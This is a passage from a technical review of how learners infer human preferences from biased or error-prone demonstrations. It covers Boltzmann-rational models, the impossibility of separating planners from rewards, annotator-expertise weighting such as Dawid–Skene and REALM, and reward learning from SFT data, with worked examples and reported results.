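The constant $c$ can make the limit very loose. For a Boltzmann-rational person with a beta of 1 who chooses between two options, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking the better one. The curvature falls from 0.25 when the person picks each option half the time to 0.0099 when they pick the better one 99% of the time, which raises the factor $2/c$ from 8 to about 200. The condition has to hold for every reward the learner considers, so the larger factor applies if even one of those rewards would make the person pick the better option 99% of the time.

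In experiments by Hong and colleagues, more accurate human models led to more accurate inferred rewards. They first simulated demonstrators on small grids, where the learner had to infer how much a distant goal was worth compared with a nearer stopping point. Some demonstrators underestimated the risk of slipping sideways, and others were short-sighted. The error in the inferred reward was small when the divergence between the assumed and true policies was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad.

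Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander flights from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They cloned a policy from the pooled flights and treated it as the true model of human behavior. They then gave the learner a series of human models, ranging from near-optimal flying to the cloned policy. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily as the models approached the cloned policy.

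Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and leave open how often log-concavity holds. They also reject the measure of error, because two tiny rewards can be numerically close and still rank every policy in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues' experiments don't resolve these objections, because each had a single unknown number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad. The reward therefore couldn't contain the large cancelling terms that make a nearly correct discount rate dangerous. The experiments are good evidence that small modelling errors are usually tolerable when almost all of the reward is already known, but a reward for written answers has far more unknowns.

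### The short-sighted driver

Some mistakes in the assumed model of the human are large. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different biases by altering the Bellman equation, the standard equation for planning. In this equation, the value of a situation is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of what comes next. Changing one part at a time produces simulated people who are short-sighted, too optimistic, averse to losses or convinced that they can control chance events.

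In one example, an agent on a small grid can walk to a reward at the top or another at the bottom. It plans at most four steps ahead, so its plans reach only the bottom reward, and it goes there. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats this as a choice between the two and infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. But the agent's behaviour gives no information about the top reward. Across randomly generated tasks and a driving simulator, mistakes of this type made the learner do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

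When the learner knew the bias, however, biased people were often more informative than rational ones. In the driving simulator, a driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to infer which of four rewards the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars no matter how much they valued speed, so the learner gained only 0.004 nats of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed highly enough, and merged otherwise. This gave the learner 0.70 nats, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

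Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. If someone usually picks A but picks B a third of the time, a learner that knows how reliable they are can infer that B is only slightly worse than A. If they always picked A, the learner could infer only that A is best.

The learner's model of the bias didn't have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. For short-sighted people, even confusing two forms of short-sightedness (a steep discount and a fixed planning horizon) also gave better results. This is encouraging, but the study only simulated people with one bias each, and real people have many biases at once.

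### Options the person never considered

The learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts, because of its flashy wrapping, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

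In simulations, the damage depended on which options the learner was wrong about the person having. If the person would have made the same choice from the learner's list of options as from their own, and either list was equally likely to be the true one, the errors cancelled out on average. The errors did the most harm when each list had options the other lacked and the person's list was missing the best option. The person's choice could then be the worst option on the learner's list, and the learner inferred roughly the opposite of the true reward.

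This mistake is easy to make with written demonstrations. If a demonstrator has never heard of the best answer, a learner that includes it among the demonstrator's options will treat its omission as a deliberate rejection.

### Two explanations for one soft egg

Suppose a family in the Andes boils eggs for the sea-level time and eats them soft. They may want firm eggs and not know that eggs cook more slowly at altitude, or they may know this and like soft eggs. An assistant should suggest a longer time only in the first case, but the family's behaviour is the same in both.

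Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this ambiguity into a general argument. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a function that turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward at all, there is a planner that connects the two. Watching the family cook at sea level might settle the question about soft eggs, but it can't settle the general problem, because some explanations fit everything the family would do in any situation:

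| How the family plans | What the family wants |
|---|---|
| Acts this way whatever it wants | Nothing in particular |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what it does |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything except what it does |
| Has ordinary human biases | Firm eggs |
| Has the same biases but works against its own wishes | Anything but firm eggs |

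The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that it doesn't help:

1. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour also produce it, so their program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. The explanations in the first three rows of the table need only that program plus a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest possible.
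3. The sensible explanation in the fourth row has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it applies, which makes it longer.
4. The explanation in the last row differs from the sensible one by two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate them either.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with the many details that psychologists have found in human biases. They prove the other steps, assuming a reasonable programming language. Even without the third step, a learner that can't rule out the last row can't determine whether to help the family or thwart it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, and that no amount of observation can supply them. They add that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about each other's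 mistakes.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers it an open problem to get from this table to even a rough account of what the person wants. A more accurate model of behaviour doesn't help, because a perfect one leads only to perfect mimicry. To do better than the person, a learner has to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, so Christiano calls the model of error "the main affair". He accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company.

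With unlimited data, SFT doesn't require choosing a model of human error, because it learns to mimic everything the demonstrator does, including the mistakes.

### Where the missing assumption could come from

One response is to learn people's biases from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an attempt by Shah and colleagues in 2019 to learn the biases and the reward in two separate steps. According to Chan and colleagues, this had very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality. Shah and colleagues attributed this to their neural network being a brittle substitute for exact planning. Skalse and Abate expect better models of behaviour to reduce the mismatch between the model and real behaviour but never remove it, so they ask how much mismatch a learner can tolerate.

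Learning a bias is much easier when the researcher already knows the reward, as in the calibration tasks used to estimate beta. If a cook has to make a firm egg and it comes out soft, the cook has made a mistake. This approach avoids the impossibility argument by assuming that people make the same kinds of mistake when they pursue their own goals. The assumption is plausible for typing errors and less so for judgements about what makes advice helpful.

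Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead change the form of the error model. The usual Boltzmann-rational model treats every choice as a fresh gamble. If someone walks to work by a longer route on four days running, it still predicts the shortest route on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan assume that the person picks a whole policy and sticks to it. The probability of a policy $\pi$ is

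$$P(\pi)\propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy earns on average. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but each day's walk is now evidence about which policy the person has. After four days on the longer route, the model predicts the same route again. A further setting controls how random the policies themselves are, and Laidlaw and Dragan chose a value that makes most of them nearly deterministic. Their typical person is therefore close to deterministic but not quite optimal.

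There are far too many policies to list, so a neural network represents the distribution over them. It takes the current situation and a string of random numbers, and each string makes it behave like a different person. Training rewards the network for policies that score well and differ from one another. A second network is then trained on the behavior of thousands of these simulated people to predict a person's next action from what they have done so far.

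Laidlaw and Dragan tested the predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and serve soup together. In all three kitchens, the usual Boltzmann-rational model was no better than random guessing. The new model predicted people's actions nearly as well as behaviour cloning, although its only human data came from the few minutes of the game in progress. Robot partners trained with the new model also cooperated better than those trained with the usual one, but in that test a cloned policy stood in for the human player. Giving the robots a memory of their partner's earlier actions made little difference.

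These results show that people's mistakes in the game are mostly habits rather than independent slips, which is a problem for any method that counts each repetition as new evidence. But the game's reward was known in advance. Laidlaw and Dragan expect the model to improve reward inference too, but they leave testing this to future work. The model also links only choices made by the same person. If forty people each boil their eggs for the sea-level time, the model would treat their choices as forty separate decisions and still infer that they like the result.

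## Can training learn which demonstrators to trust?

Training can learn which demonstrators to trust when the data record who gave each answer, people choose from a fixed list of labels, and most of them don't make the same mistake. On real crowdsourced labels, giving each person a learned weight led to more accurate models than weighting everyone equally. For language models, the evidence covers only classification and multiple-choice questions. These methods can also treat a well-informed minority as careless workers.

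### Error rates without an answer key

The idea comes from work on medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answer for each patient. Their model gives every observer a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the observer is to record each answer for each possible true answer.

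Suppose three people judge whether a comment is a personal attack, and half of all comments are. One person is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. If the first says "attack" and the others disagree, the odds that it is an attack are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

The comment is therefore an attack with a probability of 80%, although a majority vote says it isn't.

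This calculation needs the error rates, and measuring error rates seems to need the true answers. Expectation–maximisation (EM) gets around the problem by alternating between the two:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each true answer.
2. Estimate each person's error rates by comparing their labels with the guesses.
3. Use the error rates to recompute the probability of each possible true answer, as in the example.
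4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

The key assumption, stated in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that people's responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. Shared errors violate this assumption. If most people asked how long to boil an egg in the Andes give the sea-level time, the first step takes that time as the true answer, and the mountain cooks who gave the right time get high estimated error rates.

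With seven labels, a full confusion matrix has 42 numbers to estimate for each person. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes simpler models because the full one can overfit. MACE, which *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) uses to find spammers, has a single competence value for each annotator, the probability of giving the true answer. Otherwise, the annotator draws a label from a personal distribution, which can describe someone who always clicks the first option.

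### Expertise in robots and chess

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, brought the idea to imitation learning with a method called ILEED. When there are $K$ possible actions, it models demonstrator $i$ in situation $s$ as

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=e_i(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{1-e_i(s)}{K}$$

Here $\pi$ is the good policy to be learned, and the expertise parameter $e_i$ measures how closely demonstrator $i$ follows it instead of acting at random. Training fits the policy and each demonstrator's expertise together.

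Expertise can depend on the situation. In one simulation, an agent had to complete three tasks in a row, and each of three demonstrators was an expert at one task and almost random at the other two. The best demonstrator earned an average reward of 0.44, while the policy trained on demonstrations from all three earned 0.70.

The results with human demonstrators are less clear. Beliaev and colleagues used Mandlekar and colleagues' robot demonstrations, in which six operators fitted a square nut onto a rod. Across seven combinations of operators, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. The improvement was 6.7 to 8.0 points with two operators of similar skill and 3.3 to 4.0 points when the data mixed two skill levels, and there was no improvement with all six operators. If ILEED worked mainly by telling good operators from bad ones, the mixed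 groups should have improved most. But the two-operator groups had more room for improvement, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

A test on chess endgames gives better evidence that the learned values track skill. Beliaev and colleagues divided human players into five groups by rating but didn't tell the learner which group was strongest. The estimated expertise rose with each step up in rating, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest.

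The formula can't always separate skill from legitimate variation. Suppose every demonstrator picks A 80% of the time and B 20%. Both answers might be good and everyone an expert, or only A might be good and everyone might have an expertise of 0.6, since $0.6+0.4/2=0.8$. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the right policy if it already knows which skills each situation requires and the situations overlap in suitable ways, but it normally has to learn which skills are required too.

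ILEED also treats every mistake as random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) instead gives each person a rationality coefficient (beta) and a personal bias added to the true reward. A cook can then be very consistent and still aim for the wrong cooking time. The learner estimates the shared reward from everyone's behaviour, giving more weight to people with a high beta.

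On simulated grids, the method improved performance by an average of 30.3% over ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, but the demonstrators followed the same formula that the method assumes. In two Atari games, it made better use of a mixture of program-generated and human play than rival methods did. However, the human recordings had different colours and frame rates from the simulator, so that result may reflect mismatched recordings more than human error.

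Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that their method finds the true reward. If all the demonstrators have the same bias, the learner can explain their behaviour equally well by treating the bias as part of the shared reward. The practical version of the method makes this outcome more likely, because it penalises large personal biases.

### The weight REALM gives a label

REALM, the method of Ghiasvand and colleagues, applies ILEED's formula to language models. For a prompt $x$ with $K$ possible labels, the probability that annotator $i$ gives label $y$ is

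$$P(y\mid x,i)=e_i\,\pi(y\mid x)+\frac{1-e_i}{K}$$

The label comes from the model's prediction with probability $e_i$, and otherwise it is a uniform guess. Training fits the model and the expertise values $e_i$ together by minimising the negative log probability of the labels under this mixture. If every $e_i$ is 1, this is ordinary SFT on the answer labels.

To see what the formula does to a single label, write $\pi_y$ for the model's probability of that label and take the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Since $\nabla\pi_y=\pi_y\nabla\ln\pi_y$,

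$$-\nabla\ln\!\left(e\,\pi_y+\frac{1-e}{K}\right)=\frac{e\,\pi_y}{e\,\pi_y+(1-e)/K}\,\big(-\nabla\ln\pi_y\big)$$

The last factor is the gradient of the ordinary log loss, so the fraction is the weight that REALM gives the label. By Bayes' rule, it is also the probability that the label was not a guess. With four possible labels, the weights are:

| Model's probability for the label | Weight when e = 0.9 | Weight when e = 0.2 |
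|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

When the model gives a label a probability of 0.1, the label keeps 78% of its normal influence if it came from a trusted annotator and 9% if it came from a distrusted one. Probability weighting, which ignores who wrote the label, would reduce both to 10%. Knowing who wrote a surprising label therefore helps to distinguish a new fact from a mistake.

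The expertise values also follow a simple rule. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $e$ is

$$\frac{\pi_y-1/K}{e\,\pi_y+(1-e)/K}$$

An annotator's estimated expertise rises when the model assigns their label a probability above $1/K$, the chance of picking it at random from $K$ possible labels, and falls when the probability is below $1/K$.

Ghiasvand and colleagues interpret $e$ as the probability that the annotator is right, but their formula doesn't quite imply this, because guesses are sometimes right too. When the model is certain of the right label, the annotator's accuracy is $e+(1-e)/K$, which is 92.5% with four labels and an expertise of 0.9. This accuracy can't fall below $1/K$, so the formula can't describe someone who is wrong more often than chance. Dawid and Skene's confusion matrices can, and their method can even use such a person's answers by reversing them.

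### One label per item

Many datasets have only one label for each item. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, point out that EM then estimates that every worker is perfect, because an item's only label is also its majority label.

They compare workers with a trained model instead of with each other. Suppose one worker labels 500 comments and is right 95% of the time, while another labels 500 different comments by tossing a coin. Together, their labels are about 72% accurate. A model trained on all 1,000 labels can still learn that insults usually go with "attack". If it learns this well, it will agree with the careful worker about 95% of the time and with the other about 50%. The workers don't need to label the same comments because the model applies what it learns from one comment to similar ones.

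In Khetan and colleagues' image experiments with simulated workers, learning which workers to trust worked almost as well as knowing everyone's true error rates. They also prove that, in a simple case with two labels and equally accurate workers, a fixed budget is best spent on labelling each example once if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

The comparison fails if the model memorises the labels, because its predictions then match every annotator's. REALM therefore has to identify the unreliable annotators before the model learns their mistakes. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, training went through 450 examples about 28 times. REALM reached 51.3% accuracy when the expertise values changed quickly, but only 37.0% when they changed fifty times more slowly. Long training seems safe once the values have settled, since the unreliable annotators' expertise was still zero after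 ten times the usual number of steps.

### Results with real crowds

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on the four crowdsourced datasets described earlier. They fine-tuned two sizes of Flan-T5, a family of Google models, with 250 and 780 million parameters. All the labels came from people. Each dataset appeared in two versions, one with a single label per item and one with every label from the chosen workers. These are the accuracies for the smaller model:

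| | One label: SFT | One label: REALM | All labels: SFT | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid–Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7% | 92.4% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| WikiToxicity | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Sent-Polarity | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| GoEmotions | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

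On the first three datasets, REALM performed best in all 12 combinations of dataset, model size and labelling scheme, beating the next-best method by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Its average lead was 4.2 points with one label per item, where the only other method was ordinary SFT, and 1.6 points where Dawid and Skene's method could also be used. GoEmotions served as a control because its trained raters were similarly accurate. On that dataset, REALM scored between 0.2 points below and 0.4 points above the best other method, so it did little harm when annotators differed little in accuracy.

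The design favours REALM because, for each dataset, Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the workers who agreed most and least with trusted labels. WikiAttack's pool, for example, contained the 150 best and the 150 worst. The results show that REALM can separate very good workers from very bad ones without using the trusted labels, but its gain would probably be smaller with an ordinary crowd.

### Simulated annotators, including some worse than chance

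A larger set of experiments used five multiple-choice datasets and pools of three simulated annotators, who each labelled a third of the questions. In the hardest pool, one was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. The other pools had either two reliable annotators or one who was right half the time. REALM beat ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average. In the 135 configurations that used a single dataset, REALM had a statistically significant gain in 99 and a statistically significant loss in 4.

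REALM's largest gain is little evidence about how well it handles ordinary noise. On PIQA, a test of choosing which of two ways to do an everyday task will work, the largest model scored 26.3% after ordinary SFT and 76.5% with REALM. The two weak annotators in this pool were right 10% of the time. Random guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so they were choosing wrong answers deliberately or had misread the instructions, although Ghiasvand and colleagues call them near-random. About 63% of the training labels were wrong, so ordinary SFT taught the model to choose wrong answers.

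REALM's average loss would also have been lower if the model had learned the reversed answers and trusted the two bad annotators (0.45, compared with 0.57 for the right answers). Flan-T5 probably avoided this because its existing knowledge of everyday objects made its answers agree with the reliable annotator's from the start. A model without that knowledge could have learned to trust the wrong annotators.

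PIQA also accounts for most of the apparent benefit of larger models. In the hardest pool with uniform errors, REALM's average gain rose from 6.7 to 10.5 to 17.3 points across three model sizes. Without PIQA, the gains were 8.0, 8.3 and 9.0 points.

The method still works when its assumption that errors are uniform guesses is somewhat wrong. Two further tests used other kinds of error. In one, mistakes fell mostly on the next option in the list, and in the other, each annotator's mistakes always moved the answer by a fixed number of places. On the three datasets with four or five options, the largest model's average gain in the hardest pool was 8.3 points with next-option errors and 6.9 with fixed shifts, compared with 7.4 with uniform errors.

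The fixed-shift results for PIQA and PubMedQA are less useful because these datasets have only two and three options, respectively. One annotator's shift wraps around to the right answer, so that annotator never errs. Seven of REALM's ten losses came from PubMedQA with fixed shifts, probably because there was less bad data to discount.

The learned expertise values ranked the annotators correctly for every dataset and pool, but the values themselves were less reliable. Annotators who were right half the time received values from 0.33 to 0.82 on the datasets with more than two options, and on PIQA a reliable annotator received only 0.28 in the hardest pool.

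### When the minority is right

None of these simulations includes a plausible mistake. Mistakes that depend on an option's place in a list are hard for a model to learn as a general rule, but giving the sea-level cooking time is easy to learn. If most annotators choose that time, the model learns it and the mountain cooks' estimated expertise falls. If there are four possible times, a mountain cook's estimated expertise is 0.2, and the model gives the correct time a probability of 2%, that cook's label has only 2% of its normal weight. Ordinary SFT would at least have kept the correct answer in proportion to how often people gave it.

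*NUTMEG* (2025) warns that traditional annotator models can make careful people who disagree systematically look incompetent, even when both sides are right. Its method estimates separate true labels for different groups of annotators. In simulations where the minority supplied a quarter as much data as the majority, it recovered most of the right labels for both groups. Accuracy was still lower for the minority and fell by a further 4.2% on average as the share of careless labels rose from zero to 25%. Some items had too few minority annotators to tell disagreement from carelessness.

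Independently checked answers would help training learn which demonstrators to trust when a question has a right answer. For questions of taste, a low expertise value mainly means that the demonstrator disagrees with the model.

### Why the formula doesn't fit free text

REALM requires a fixed set of labels, which written demonstrations don't have. Treating each token as a label would hardly change ordinary SFT. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so a random guess would produce any particular token with a probability of about 0.000008. Even if the writer's expertise is 0.2 and the model gives a token a probability of only 0.001, the token's weight is 0.97, compared with 1 in ordinary SFT. Almost anything a person writes, including a confident factual error, is more plausible than a random token and would therefore keep most of its weight.

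A useful version of the method would need a realistic account of how weak demonstrators write. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest replacing the uniform guess with another distribution over tokens. They also note that one value per person is too simple, because someone can be reliable about cooking and unreliable about medicine. A version with a separate value for each annotator and task beat ordinary SFT in all 27 simulated configurations, but each task still had fixed answers. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters, and a much stronger model might resist some of the noise without help.

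### Confidence scores and rankings

Other methods need more information than the demonstrator's name. Beliaev and Pedarsani list several that need either a confidence score for the demonstrations or a subset known to come from experts. This information can reveal an error that most demonstrators share, if whoever provides it doesn't make the same error.

A learner can also use rankings to outperform the best demonstration. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, which learns a reward that gives higher totals to higher-ranked demonstrations, then trains a policy to maximise it. If higher-ranked runs of a game get further, the learned reward may keep rising past the point the best run reached.

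The main tests used 12 demonstrations by partly trained programs in each of eight Atari games. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven of the games. In Breakout, it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored more than 13,000. When novice human players gave the demonstrations and the rankings were correct, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games.

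When paid crowdworkers compared the programs' runs, their combined choices were right for only 63 to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX trained on those choices still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For written answers, people would have to rank whole responses, and the policy's gains would depend on whether the learned reward remains accurate for answers better than any in its training data.

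## Do rewards learned from demonstrations remove the assumption in language models?

Rewards learned from demonstrations mostly don't remove the assumption. The usual methods look for a reward that explains what demonstrators wrote, so a common mistake gets a high reward. Optimising such a reward often beats plain SFT, but in nearly all the tests the demonstrators were strong models whose answers were worth copying. A limit on what the reward can express, a comparison with a weaker model or an outside check can make the reward less dependent on the demonstrator.

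### From copying answers to scoring them

Instead of copying demonstrations directly, the model can learn a reward from them and then train to earn that reward. With the usual penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_0$, the best policy is again

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

The reward $r$ is unknown at the start, so training alternates between reward and policy:

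1. The model answers prompts from the demonstration set.
2. A reward update raises the scores of the demonstrations and lowers those of the model's own answers.
3. A policy update makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

This is a descendant of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method that inferred what Pittsburgh's taxi drivers wanted.

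### Learning the reward and the policy together

In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) applied this loop to SFT, choosing the reward whose best policy gives the demonstrations the highest likelihood. As with the Boltzmann-rational model, if the reward can take any value, the optimum is the demonstrators' distribution $p$, the same as for SFT.

Their simpler version, which has no separate reward model, shows how close the two methods are. Its gradient is

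$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(y)\big]-\mathbb E_{\tilde y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\ln\pi(\tilde y)\big]$$

The second term averages to zero because $\sum_y\pi(y)\nabla\ln\pi(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)$ and probabilities always add up to 1. On average, then, it doesn't push the model away from its own answers, and only the SFT gradient remains. The algorithm used in practice still differs from SFT because it reuses older answers and passes the difference through a nonlinear function.

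Bounding the reward also keeps the model from putting nearly all its probability on the demonstrated answer. Suppose a reference model gives three possible answers equal probability, and the only demonstration shows the last one. SFT pushes that answer towards 100%. With rewards limited to between 0 and 1 and $\tau=0.5$, that answer gets about 79% and the others about 11% each. (The formula printed in the paper doubles the shares of the other two, which would make the total exceed 1.) The bound leaves the other answers the same probability whether the demonstration is right or wrong.

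Models wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's subtitle says "human demonstration". One experiment used replies from Anthropic's models that crowdworkers had preferred. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with the paper's method scored higher on average than after SFT. The abstract claims robustness to low-quality data, but this experiment used the 10,000 replies that a reward model had scored highest, and the same reward model scored the results. Training also alternated between the reward and the policy only once, because repeated sampling is slow.

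The simpler version trained on 50,000 dialogues generated by ChatGPT. It raised the average score of Zephyr-7B, which had already been through SFT, from 59.48% to 61.03% on six standard tests. SPIN, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer demonstrations to its own answers, reached 61.02%. Pythia scored 37.27% after SFT and 37.69% with the new method.

### The reward already inside SFT

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT is already a form of reward learning. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the model's score for token $a$ after text $s$, and let $V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, so that the token's log-probability is $\ln\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring rewards, treats these scores as estimates of future reward. The reward for token $a_t$ after text $s_t$ is then $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})$, where $s_{t+1}$ is the text with the token added.

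Without discounting or an extra penalty on the reward, inverse Q-learning maximises the demonstrations' total reward minus the starting value $V(s_0)$. The value after the last token is zero, so the terms regroup:

$$\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)=\sum_t\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big]=\sum_t\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the log-likelihood that SFT maximises.

The same equation shows why the reward does not model demonstrators' errors. An answer's total reward is its log probability plus $V(s_0)$, a constant for each prompt. If 60% of demonstrators give the sea-level time for boiling an egg in the Andes and 30% give the correct time, a model that fits them well assigns the sea-level answer $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, more reward than the correct one. Another theorem in the paper bounds the learned reward's distance from a reward that explains the demonstrators' answers,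 not its distance from what makes an answer good.

The paper's practical method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, rewards each token by how much its log probability rose between the halfway checkpoint and the end of SFT. In one example, the researchers changed "5 × 1.2" to "5 × 2.2" in a calculation of overtime pay, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. The reward is useful for catching mistakes that demonstrators rarely make, but there is no reason to expect it to be low for a mistake that most of them make.

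The tests used four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and 100,000 prompts with model-written answers from the Open-Orca dataset. GPT-4o preferred the new models' answers to those of the SFT models in 55 to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and test. The range was 51 to 59% for SPIN and 53 to 61% for GSIL, another method that learns from demonstrations and the model's own answers.

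The equivalence doesn't explain these gains by itself. When the reward was the final model's log probability alone, without subtracting the halfway checkpoint's, 11 of the 12 win rates fell below 50%. Log probabilities are never positive, so extra tokens can only lower the reward, and the model learns to stop early. The subtraction removes much of this bias, but it also makes the reward favor answers that SFT was making more likely, rather than answers that are likely after SFT.

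### Rewarding the direction of change

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, use the whole change from pretraining to SFT as the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

They then optimise it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This stage doesn't need human-written answers, so it can use prompts that the demonstrations don't cover.

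If the reference model is the SFT model, as is usual, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_{\text{base}})^{1/\tau}$. This carries on in whatever direction SFT moved the model. Suppose there are only two answers about the egg, demonstrators give the sea-level time 60% of the time, and SFT copies them exactly. With $\tau=0.5$, one of the values in the experiments, the outcome depends on where the pretrained model started:

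| Sea-level answers before SFT | After SFT | After optimising the log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 60% | 17% |

In the second case, the method outperforms its demonstrators on an error that most of them share. Lowering the temperature to near zero would always give the sea-level time in both cases. The log ratio still doesn't model demonstrator error, but it only assumes that demonstrators are better than the pretrained model, not that they are right, and it amplifies the damage they do where they are worse.

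The main experiment used Tulu 2, a mixture of 326,000 human-written and model-written examples, for SFT, and it used prompts from UltraFeedback for PPO. Mistral-7B's average over four benchmarks rose from 29.96% after SFT to 32.43% after PPO with the reward learned from demonstrations, compared with 28.29% for SPIN and 24.22% for longer SFT. Llama 3 8B's score on checkable instructions rose from 28.4% to 41.5%, while PPO with a reward model trained on preferences reached 31.1%. But its GPQA score when it wrote out its reasoning fell from 25.7% to 18.3%.

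Some of the apparent gain in chat quality may come from longer answers. In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote 9,000 additional demonstrations. PPO then raised Llama's win rate against a reference model from 14.3% to 23.5%, but the length-corrected rate fell from 19.7% to 19.2%. Zhang and colleagues also warn that poor demonstrations or overfitting during SFT may make the reward less reliable on new prompts.

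### Eight features and a classifier

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that restricts what the reward can depend on. PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A classifier called a discriminator uses these numbers, their squares and their products to separate demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's probability that an answer is a demonstration. A developer can read the discriminator's weights to see what raises the reward.

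The demonstrators were again models. GPT-5.1 wrote answers for adults and for children, with a separate discriminator for each audience, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a second dataset. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained models' answers with those of the original chat model. These are the win rates, leaving out ties:

| Model and demonstrations | SFT | PARED alone | SFT, then PARED |
|---|---|---|---|
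| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 by GPT-5.1 | 79.0% | 72.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 500 by GPT-5.1 | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 4,000 by GPT-5.1 | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4,000 by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

In the first row's setting, DPO after SFT reached 82.0%. Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after SFT reached 73.8%, which suggests that the demonstrations added something useful. But with Gemma, the same reward reached 75.9% and beat PARED by 14 points.

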